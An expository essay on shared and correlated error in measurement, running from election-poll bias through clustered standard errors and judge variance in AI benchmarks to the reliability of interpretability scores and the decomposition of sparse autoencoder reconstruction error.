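Unlike the laboratory measurements, polls can be checked against a true value, the election result. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 US state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of a campaign, which limits the effect of voters changing their minds. In a separate set of 7,040 polls, the average error was about as large a week before the election as a month before.

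A pollster who interviews 800 people usually reports a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. This is the half-width of a 95% interval, so if the 800 were a simple random sample of voters, the poll's error would exceed it only about one time in twenty. The margin implies a standard uncertainty of about 1.8 points. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that the real error, measured as a root mean square (the square root of the average squared error), was about 3.5 points, about twice that standard uncertainty.

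| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual root mean square error, in points | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Error expected from random sampling | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 95% intervals that contained the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Average size of the error shared by polls of one election | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The last row comes from a statistical model. Let $v_r$ be the Republican share of the two-party vote in election $r$, and let poll $i$ have $n_i$ respondents and take place $t_i$ days from the election. The model treats the poll's result as a normal random number with mean $p_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, where

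$$\mathrm{logit}(p_i)=\mathrm{logit}(v_r)+\alpha_r+\beta_r t_i,\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}+\tau_r^2$$

The logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds. The terms $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_r t_i$ describe an error that is the same for all polls of an election, except that it drifts over time. The variance contains the usual sampling term and an extra term $\tau_r^2$ for all other differences between polls.

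Extra noise in individual polls, without any shared error, does not appear to explain how far polling averages miss election results. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated polls with no bias and twice the usual sampling variance, and the averages of these polls were still much closer to the results than the averages of real polls. When they fitted the model to simulated polls that had only sampling error, it estimated a shared error of about 0.2 points, close to the correct value of zero.

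Averaging polls removes independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose that polls of a Senate race share an error of 2.1 points and that each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. One poll then has a typical error of 2.9 points. The average of ten polls has a typical error of 2.2 points, and the average of a hundred has 2.1. Someone who assumed independence would expect 0.63 points for ten polls and 0.2 for a hundred. Those estimates are too small by factors of 3.5 and about 10, and the understatement grows as more polls are averaged.

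Polls may share errors because they use similar methods. Telephone polls all miss people without telephones. Pollsters use similar rules to guess who will vote, so a surprise in turnout affects them all, and they make similar corrections for people who don't answer. Across all the elections the errors averaged about zero, so the polls did not consistently favor one party. Within a state, though, errors in different races were correlated, at 0.45 between governor and Senate races, 0.50 between president and Senate, and 0.39 between governor and president. Errors in a forecast of how many races a party will win therefore don't fully cancel across races, just as they don't fully cancel in an average of polls.

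For a single poll the mistake is different, because the pollster has left out all error apart from sampling error. That error would need to be included even if it had no correlation with anything. The mistake becomes an omitted covariance only when someone combines several polls. Part of the gap is also ordinary variance from weighting respondents to match the population. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that weighting should raise the standard error of some leading polls by about 30%, but most pollsters ignore it. The division into shared and independent error also depends on the model. This model counts consistent differences between polling firms as independent error, and one that treated them as bias would give different shares.

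A shared error that stays constant during a campaign cancels when one subtracts last week's poll from this week's, so polls can track a change in support better than the level of support. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) reports that pollsters still count only sampling error when they compute the margin of error, and proposes a broader margin based on the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

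### Questions that come in clusters

AI evaluations have a similar problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's score is usually its average over them. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average, is normally the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. This formula is right only if the questions are independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong.

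Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the social scientists' remedy, the clustered standard error. If $d_i$ is the score on question $i$ minus the average score, and $n$ is the number of questions, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs } i<j} d_i\,d_j$$

The double sum adds the cross terms for every pair of questions in the same cluster. It omits pairs from different clusters, on the assumption that they are independent.

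MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Using scores from Anthropic's models, Miller got a naive standard error of 0.86 percentage points and a standard error of 1.62 after clustering the ten versions of each problem. Clustering multiplied the estimated variance by 3.55, a factor called the design effect. With ten questions per cluster ($b=10$), Kish's formula for the design effect, $1+(b-1)\rho$, implies a within-cluster correlation $\rho$ of 0.28. The 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

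The effect varies a lot between benchmarks. DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, had a clustered standard error about three times the naive one. RACE-H, another reading test, has only three or four questions per passage, and its clustered standard error was about 10% larger than the naive one.

Such differences can change a conclusion. Suppose two models with these MGSM standard errors differ by 2.5 points. The naive standard error of the difference is 1.22 points, so the gap is just over two standard errors, which many researchers would call significant. With the clustered standard error of 2.29 points, the gap is only 1.1 standard errors.

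But if both models answered the same questions, even the clustered standard error is probably too large. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so the models' scores are positively correlated, which reduces the variance of the difference between them. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, that variance falls by half. (Miller's example of this case gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) The standard error in the MGSM comparison would then be 1.62 points.

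*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes clustered standard errors and can treat repeated answers to one question as a cluster. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual standard errors understate uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions, because they rely on an approximation that needs large samples.

### One prompt and one judge for every question

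Clustering accounts for correlation between questions on the same passage, but a benchmark can also have an error that affects every question. Evaluators normally choose one wording for the instructions, and often one language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. If the wording suits the tested model badly or the judge is strict, all the scores may shift together.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures these effects with a framework called Total Evaluation Error. It divides the variance of a score into components for the question, the prompt, the combination of the two, and so on. Leaving out the terms for temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and for judges, the variance of an average score is

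$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $V$ the number of prompt wordings and $R$ the number of repeated answers. More questions reduce every term except the second, which depends only on the number of prompts. With a single prompt, that term leaves no trace in the scatter between questions, like the error of the standard resistor.

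Suppose scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points, and the choice of prompt shifts the average score with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 200 questions, the naive standard error is 2.8 points and the correct one is 3.0, so the prompt hardly matters. With 10,000 questions, the naive standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the correct one falls only to 1.1. Messing's simulations show the same pattern, with naive intervals missing the true value more often as the number of questions grows.

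In the main safety experiment, Messing took 141 prompt-response pairs from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had judges classify each response as safe or unsafe. The experiment ran every combination of five instruction wordings, three temperatures and three judges eight times per response, which took 50,760 model calls and cost about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

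The naive standard error in this experiment was 43% too small. The naive 95% intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% after correction. In another experiment, in which judges rated political ideology on a scale, the naive intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 93% after correction. Most of the variance from the evaluator's choices in that experiment arose because some judges gave higher ratings than others overall, and adding questions can't average out that difference.

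On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the naive standard error was 57% smaller than the corrected one, but the naive intervals still contained each model's average score 93% of the time. If the naive standard error had been 57% too small for this purpose, the coverage would have been about 60%. Messing explains that the choice of prompt had little effect on two of the three models. The corrected interval also allows for the choice of which models to test, which is irrelevant to someone who wants the score of one particular model. In a related simulation on MMLU, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide.

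The formula adds the components' variances and omits covariances, which is justified if the effects are independent, as the model assumes. Messing simulated violations of this and other assumptions and found errors of at most 9% in the projected results. The percentages are less robust because they depend on the scale. The share of variance due to judges disagreeing about particular responses is 44% on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale. Averaging over judges also doesn't remove a bias they all share, just as averaging polls doesn't remove a bias common to all the polls.

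### The same error bar for two different questions

An error bar can also be too large because it includes variation that is irrelevant to what is being measured. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things a benchmark score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

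If a model always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly and fails the other 50, it scores exactly 50% on every run, so there is no uncertainty about its benchmark accuracy. The usual formula still gives a standard error of 5 points because it treats the questions as a random sample. That figure is right for generalized accuracy, since another 100 questions might have been easier or harder.

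*New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, illustrates the difference with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. The full study covers 22 language models and three benchmarks, and it recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions.

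The models can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. On the tables, they answered repeated questions more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions, which the averages alone don't show. Repeating questions would therefore help more with the fallacies, and adding new questions would help more with the tables.

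### Scores for explanations of features

The same questions apply to interpretability benchmarks. Researchers often use automated interpretability to test whether an SAE's features mean anything. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. Another language model then tests the description, for example by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. A description that predicts well gets a high score.

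van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much these scores depend on the procedure. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score. Simulation measures how well the description predicts the strength of the activation on each token. Detection asks whether a passage activates the feature at all, and fuzzing asks whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones. Purity measures whether the strongest activations belong to the described concept.

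They then changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description. For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the scores reveal almost nothing lasting about individual features. The results for Pythia-160M were:

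| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | -0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | -0.01 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

When a feature was scored again on new example passages from the same collection, its simulation score was unrelated to its previous one. Rewording the description made little difference, except to fuzzing scores. The low values in the first row may partly reflect a real difference, because a feature may be easier to describe in ordinary prose than in computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

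They compared these effects with the effect of the SAE's design. For this they defined the variance due to method as a sum of four components:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{method}}=\sigma^2_{\text{corpus}}+\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}+\sigma^2_{\text{explainer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{phrasing}}$$

The sum was larger than the variance due to SAE design for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and SAE design for less than 7%. SAE design accounted for its largest share of the variance, 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the collection of text accounted for 50%.

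A plain sum like this is correct only if the four effects are uncorrelated. Testing every combination of text, draw, model and wording could have shown whether they interact, but this experiment tested only some, so van der Ben and colleagues call their estimates approximate. The sum could be too small or too large. This hardly matters for simulation on Pythia-160M, because one component alone is more than eight times as large as the one for SAE design.

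The implications for ranking SAEs are less clear. Researchers usually compare two SAEs by their average scores over many features. If the draw of examples affects each feature independently, averaging over 250 features reduces that noise by a factor of about 16, so a component that is large for individual features may be negligible for the average. But the choice of text can shift all the features' scores together, and averaging doesn't reduce that shift. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four collections of text, while average detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Judging how reliable a comparison of SAEs is would require the covariance between features, which the four components don't include.

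The problem is more serious for anyone who wants to pick out individual features. When new examples were drawn, the ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found related problems in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Rerunning a test on the same SAE with a different random seed changed the results more than researchers assume, and two of the metrics failed so many checks that Chanin advises against using them.

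van der Ben and colleagues used the same language model, Gemini Flash, to score every description. If it is too generous to certain kinds of description, the error is present in all of their scores, and none of the four components can reveal it.

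## Splitting the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders

The unexplained variance in a model's activations could come from features that a larger SAE would learn, from structure that no sparse explanation represents well, or from the SAE's own mistakes. Engels et al. (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) tried to measure how much comes from each. Part of their decomposition is exact, but the rest depends on an extrapolation and on assumptions about covariance.

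Engels and colleagues used three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. To study the effect of SAE size, they focused on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, because Gemma Scope has the most SAEs for those layers. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations.

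### Predicting the error from the activation

Write $e=x-\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts this error from the activation itself, and used it to divide the error in two (the formulas omit a constant term):

$$B^*=\arg\min_B\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx-e\rVert^2,\qquad e=\underbrace{B^*x}_{\text{linear error}}+\underbrace{(e-B^*x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

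They fitted $B$ on a random 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the other 97,000. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of variance that a prediction accounts for. It ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE, which they summarize as about half. The errors of wider SAEs, and of SAEs with more active features per token, were harder to predict.

If the SAE has not learned certain features, its error should be partly predictable from the activation. Whenever such a feature is active, its direction appears in both the activation and the error, so a linear map can predict that part of the error. A linear map is much worse at predicting mistakes such as activating the wrong feature, because the SAE's choice of features depends on thresholds.

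A second regression predicted only the squared length of the error. Engels and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 70% to 95% for all their SAEs, although they also describe low values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. This $R^2$ is the share of the token-to-token variation in error size that the regression explains, not the share of the error itself. If every error had a predictable length and a random direction, the second regression would have an $R^2$ of 100% and the first would have an $R^2$ of zero.

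There is a simple reason why length might be so predictable. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features, where feature $i$ has direction $y_i$ and strength $s_i$ when active. By Pythagoras, the squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features. The dot product of the error with the fixed vector $\sum_i s_i y_i$ gives the same sum, so the squared length is exactly a linear function. It is only roughly linear if the strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the correlation between the squared length and its best linear prediction is $3/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.90, for an $R^2$ of 82%. (The paper gives a correlation of 0.73 because of an arithmetic slip.)

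### Where the split adds up

Because the split comes from a least-squares fit, the variances of the linear and nonlinear errors add up exactly to the variance of the reconstruction error on the tokens used for the fit.

On new tokens the cross term is small but not zero. Each coordinate of the error in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 fitted coefficients, about 2.4% of the number of training tokens. Under the usual textbook assumptions, the two variances would then sum to more than the variance of the error, by about 5% of the nonlinear part. If the nonlinear part is 12% of the activation variance, the excess is about 0.6 percentage points. The random split puts tokens from the same 300 passages in both the training and test sets, so the test is less demanding than one on new documents.

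Even when the variances of the two parts add up, the labels "linear" and "nonlinear" may be wrong. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks represent more features than they have dimensions, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that the remainder may not be purely nonlinear. If the missing features' directions overlap with those of other features, a linear map can recover them only partly, and some of their variance ends up in the "nonlinear" error. Engels and colleagues make a similar point in their appendix.

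The figures in the 15% to 72% range are equally weighted averages of $R^2$ over the coordinates of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that such an average isn't necessarily the share of total error variance that the regression predicts. The scikit-learn function *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* offers both an equally weighted average ("uniform_average", the default) and one weighted by variance ("variance_weighted").

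For example, an error vector might have two coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1. If the regression predicts 20% of the first and 80% of the second, the plain average is 50%, but the regression has predicted only 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 of the 10 units of variance, or 26%. If the two percentages are swapped, the plain average is still 50%, but the true share is 74%. The linear and nonlinear shares add up to 100% whether the average is plain or weighted by variance, so the choice creates no cross term. But "about half of the error vector" may not be half of the squared error, and the plain average alone isn't enough to tell whether it is too high or too low.

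Weighting by variance can hide things too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

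The formula has no cross term because the two parts are perpendicular. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that layer explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. The total FVU was correct, but as an estimate of the FVU in those other directions, it was too low by a factor of about 890.

This problem barely affects the SAEs that Engels and colleagues used. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the median ratio of the FVU outside the first component to the total FVU was at most 1.05. The ratio was 2.1 in the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 in Qwen Scope, another public collection. The Qwen Scope ratio fell to about 1.03 after Delisle and Tan removed the tokens with extreme activations.

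FVU also depends on how tokens are weighted. *PSA*, a forum post about competing definitions of FVU, compares the ratio of two averages (the definition used so far) with the average of per-token ratios. According to the post, the software packages SAELens and SAEBench use the second definition, which gives more weight to tokens whose activations are close to the mean.

In the per-token version, linear and nonlinear error need not add up to the total error. Least squares makes the plain average of their products zero, but dividing each product by that token's squared distance from the mean can make the average nonzero. Suppose the product is +1 on a token whose squared distance is 10, and -1 on a token whose squared distance is 2. The products average zero before division, but afterward they are 0.1 and -0.5, which average -0.2.

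### Features that are still absent

Engels and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the error a bigger SAE would remove. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they compared SAEs of different widths that all had about 60 active features per token. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the width grew, so they drew a horizontal line through it. For the total they fitted a power law plus a constant. With $W$ for the number of features, the published fits are

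$$\mathrm{FVU}(W)\approx 0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317},\qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}\approx 0.122$$

The part that shrinks with width they attributed to absent features, meaning features that the SAE has not yet learned. The gap between the two constants is the linear error that would remain in an SAE of unlimited size. "Linear error" is therefore narrower here than in the regression, where $B^*x$ also includes the absent features. Evaluating the fits at two widths gives this breakdown (the calculation is not in the paper):

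| Share of activation variance | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Remaining linear error | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear error | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total FVU | 31.1% | 21.9% | 18.6% |

The rows must add up because each of the first two is the difference between two curves. But the boundary between those two rows depends entirely on where the fitted curve levels off, far beyond any measured width. According to the fit, halving the absent-features band takes about nine times as many features, so the data approach the limit slowly and constrain it weakly. Shi and colleagues describe the constant as a property of the fitted curve rather than a proved minimum for all methods.

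Another experiment in the same paper shows how uncertain the boundary is. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's feature directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that chooses more carefully which features to activate and how strongly. The constants became 0.136 for the total error and 0.117 for the nonlinear error, and the shrinking term became $2.342\,W^{-0.272}$.

At 16,384 features, the new fits attribute 16.7% of the variance to absent features, 1.9% to the remaining linear error, and 11.7% to the nonlinear error. The SAE's feature directions are unchanged, so it lacks the same features as before, but the estimate for absent features has risen by a third and the estimate for the remaining linear error has fallen by 70%. Their sum has barely changed, from 18.9% to 18.6%. The data seem to determine that sum fairly well, but not how much of it comes from features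 a larger SAE would learn and how much from linear structure it would never learn.

Even if the limit were known exactly, covariance between the components of the error would still be a problem. Engels and colleagues model the error as the sum of three components: absent features, a dense part of the activation that sparse features can't represent, and error that the SAE introduces. The variance of the total error is the sum of the three components' variances and three cross terms. Subtracting one curve from another counts the cross terms that involve absent features as part of the absent-features band.

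For example, suppose the absent features have a variance of 10 and the dense part has a variance of 6.4, with a correlation of 0.5 and no introduced error. The covariance is 0.5 × √64 = 4, and the total error includes it twice, giving 10 + 6.4 + 8 = 24.4. As the SAE grows, the error falls to 6.4, so the subtraction assigns 18 to the absent features, although their own variance is 10. If the correlation were negative, the subtraction would assign them too little. Nobody appears to have measured these correlations in a real model.

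Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They used an SAE's reconstructions as stand-ins for activations, since the features in them are known, and hid some of the features. They imitated the dense part by adding random noise to the stand-in activations, and the introduced error by adding noise to the reconstructions. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error. But the noise was unrelated to the features, so all three cross terms were close to zero by design. The test also failed on a sum of random directions, even without noise, which suggests that the method depends on how features are arranged.

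### Do the parts differ in kind?

If linear error consists mostly of unlearned features, a second SAE should be able to find them. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 features, whose linear and nonlinear errors were roughly equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Across all 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was also noticeably harder to predict than the length of the linear error. These differences are in the expected direction, but five points is a modest gap for two errors that are supposed to be different things.

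They also added each part back to the reconstruction inside the running model. Each reduced the extra loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a little more than expected for the linear part. How one measures size matters here. Two uncorrelated parts of equal variance each have 50% of the variance of the error but about 71% of its length, so the two shares of length add up to 141%. Engels and colleagues compared the results with both measures. (Errors of equal size can also affect the output differently depending on their direction, which is a separate subject.)

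Later work gives some support to the idea of a dense part. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) took the SAE features that are active on a large share of tokens in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace they span from the activations, and trained a new SAE. The new SAE learned far fewer such features. Removing an equally large set of sparser features did not have this effect, so the dense features seem to reflect something in the model rather than an accident of training. This makes it more plausible that some linear error is dense structure, and not sparse features that a larger SAE would learn.

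*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same split to SAEs trained only on clinical text, again for Gemma 2 9B. Their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of the Gemma Scope SAEs. The paper concludes that the specialized SAEs had learned linear features that the general ones missed. That seems reasonable, but a higher nonlinear share of the error doesn't necessarily mean more nonlinear error. If the total error falls from 30% to 20% of the activation variance while the nonlinear part stays at 12%, the nonlinear share rises from 40% to 60%.

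### The cross term between reconstruction and error

The linear and nonlinear errors are uncorrelated with each other, but the reconstruction and the error generally are correlated. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If this were the only fault, the reconstruction would have 81% of the variance, the error 1% and the cross term 18%, as in the earlier shrinkage example. The unexplained share would be 1% by the FVU, but 19% if it included everything outside the reconstruction's variance. The 19% includes the cross term, even though multiplying the reconstruction by 1/0.9 would remove the error completely.

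No feature is absent in this example, but all of the error is also linear error because it is a fixed multiple of $x$. Engels and colleagues considered whether their regression was only undoing such shrinkage. If so, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. They measured about 0.5, so the regression does more than undo uniform shrinkage.

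Uneven shrinkage is harder to rule out. If an SAE perfectly reconstructs three quarters of each activation's squared length and returns a shrunken copy of the rest, the error points along the shrunken quarter. Its cosine similarity with the whole activation is then √0.25, or 0.5. The measured value is therefore consistent with an SAE that has found every feature but makes some of them too weak.

In real SAEs the cross term can be negative. At 16,384 features the fitted FVU was 31%. If the reconstruction is 10% shorter than the activation, and the same ratio holds for deviations from the mean, the reconstruction has 81% of the activation's variance. The two shares add up to 112%, so the cross term must be about -12%. This is a rough estimate, because the 10% is a general figure for Gemma Scope, not a measurement of this SAE. But it shows that the shrinkage example is a poor model of the whole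 error. The other convention would give 19% here, which is less than the FVU, whereas in the shrinkage example it gave the larger figure.

The negative sign comes from the nonlinear error. Call that error $n$. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$\hat{x}=(I-B^*)\,x-n$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is a linear function of $x$, so its covariance with $n$ is zero on the fitted data. The total covariance between $\hat{x}$ and $n$, summed over coordinates, is therefore exactly minus the variance of $n$. In plain terms, whatever the SAE adds by mistake appears in the reconstruction with one sign and in the error with the other. With a nonlinear error of 12.2%, the cross term between it and the reconstruction is -24.4%. The linear error would have to contribute about +12% to produce the estimated total of -12%.

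Training limits such correlations but does not eliminate them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives constraints on the relation between feature activity and the error of an optimal sparse dictionary (the set of directions from which an SAE builds its reconstructions). These constraints loosen as the sparsity penalty gets stronger. Reporting both the FVU and the variance of the reconstruction reveals the remaining cross term, which is 100% minus their sum.

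### Shares that overlap

Engels and colleagues next tested whether nearby parts of the model could predict the error at layer 20. Their predictors were the SAE reconstructions of three inputs to that layer's residual stream: the previous residual stream, an attention output and an MLP output. Individually, these predicted 6% to 10% of the whole error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

The attention and MLP blocks compute their outputs from the residual stream, so the three predictors partly contain the same information. Adding their separate $R^2$ values counts that information more than once, so the sum does not show that neighboring parts explain more than 20% of the error.

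Two predictors are enough to see the effect. Let $A$ and $C$ each have a variance of 1, let each have a correlation of $r$ with the target, and let their correlation with each other be $\rho$. Because the two are interchangeable, the best joint prediction gives them equal weight, and it is a multiple of $A+C$. The variance of $A+C$ is $2+2\rho$. If the target also has a variance of 1, its covariance with $A+C$ is $2r$. The joint share is the squared covariance divided by the variance:

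$$R^2_{\text{joint}}=\frac{(2r)^2}{2+2\rho}=\frac{2r^2}{1+\rho}$$

Suppose that each predictor alone accounts for 10% of the target, so $r^2=0.1$. If they are uncorrelated, the joint share is 20%, and adding the shares is correct. At a correlation of 0.8, the joint share is 11%, so the second predictor adds only about one percentage point. If each predictor alone accounts for 60%, the shares sum to 120%. The joint share can't exceed 100%, so by the formula the predictors must have a correlation of at least 0.2.

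Two predictors can also account for more of the target's variance together than the sum of their separate shares. If their correlation is -0.5 and each accounts for 10% alone, they account for 40% together. This happens because each contains variation unrelated to the target, and much of that variation cancels when the predictors are added.

The nonlinear error $n$ is itself an extreme case of two variables predicting more together than separately. The activation $x$ predicts none of it, by construction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ predicted 50% of it, a result that Engels and colleagues call potentially misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of $\hat{x}$. Rearranging the formula for $\hat{x}$ gives $n=(I-B^*)x-\hat{x}$, so a linear regression on both $x$ and $\hat{x}$ would predict all of it.

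The three neighboring parts could both overlap and cancel. A joint regression can't do worse than the best single predictor on the data used to fit it, so the joint share of the whole error is at least about 10%. The separate shares don't give a useful upper limit, so finding the joint share requires fitting all three predictors together.

### Tokens that are hard for every SAE

Engels and colleagues also compared the per-token errors of SAEs ranging from about 16,000 features to about a million. For each pair, they tested how well the smaller SAE's squared error, multiplied by a single constant, predicted the larger SAE's squared error on the same token. The predictions were good, though less so for pairs that differed more in size. Large SAEs therefore mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones. Adding the size of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error to the prediction reduced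 the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

A correlation between the sizes of two SAEs' errors doesn't imply that the errors themselves are correlated. The two error vectors could have the same length on every token and still be perpendicular, in which case the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths. The token-by-token result therefore doesn't show whether averaging the reconstructions of a small and a large SAE would cancel much of the error. Determining that would require the dot products of the error vectors.

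Because the sizes of two SAEs' errors are correlated, researchers can compare the SAEs more precisely by testing both on the same tokens, just as they can compare two language models more precisely by giving both the same benchmark questions. If the SAEs' squared errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 across tokens, a researcher who tests each SAE on different tokens needs five times as many tokens per SAE to estimate the difference in mean squared error with the same precision.

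## Errors of equal size that change the output by different amounts

FVU depends on the length of the error vectors, not their direction. But later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to others, so two SAEs with the same FVU can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) tests this by comparing SAE errors with random errors of the same length.

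### Reconstructions and random vectors at the same distance

The experiment used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and public SAEs with 32 features for every dimension of its residual stream. Gurnee ran 16,000 passages of 128 tokens through the model, about 2 million tokens. Gurnee replaced every token's activation with its SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence. Gurnee then repeated the measurement with random vectors, each at the same distance from the original activation as the reconstruction.

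The SAE reconstructions produced KL divergences 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as random errors of the same size did, depending on the layer, and raised the cross-entropy loss two to four times as much. If only the size of the error mattered, the KL divergences would be about equal. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio of KL divergences was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there, because replacing one attention output changes the model much less than replacing the whole residual stream. That would explain a smaller KL divergence, but it doesn't obviously explain a smaller ratio, since the random error is smaller too.

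Shrinkage is not the cause. When Gurnee shortened each original activation to the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching each reconstruction to the length of its original activation slightly increased the KL divergence.

The ratios are averages over tokens that differ a lot. For several individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors. Some reconstructions changed the output about as much as the average random vector did, and others changed it far more.

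### One altered token

SAE errors may also be more similar across neighboring tokens than the random vectors, which Gurnee drew independently for each token. Attention blocks combine information from many tokens, so errors in a shared direction could add up in a later prediction while independent errors partly cancel.

Suppose that errors on ten earlier tokens each cause a small shift of the same size in the logits of a later prediction. If the shifts are independent, the expected KL divergence is ten times that of a single error. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, it is 10 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 37 times that of a single error. Correlation would then make the KL divergence 3.7 times as large as it is for independent errors, which is within the range that Gurnee measured, even if each SAE error on its own raised it no more than a random one.

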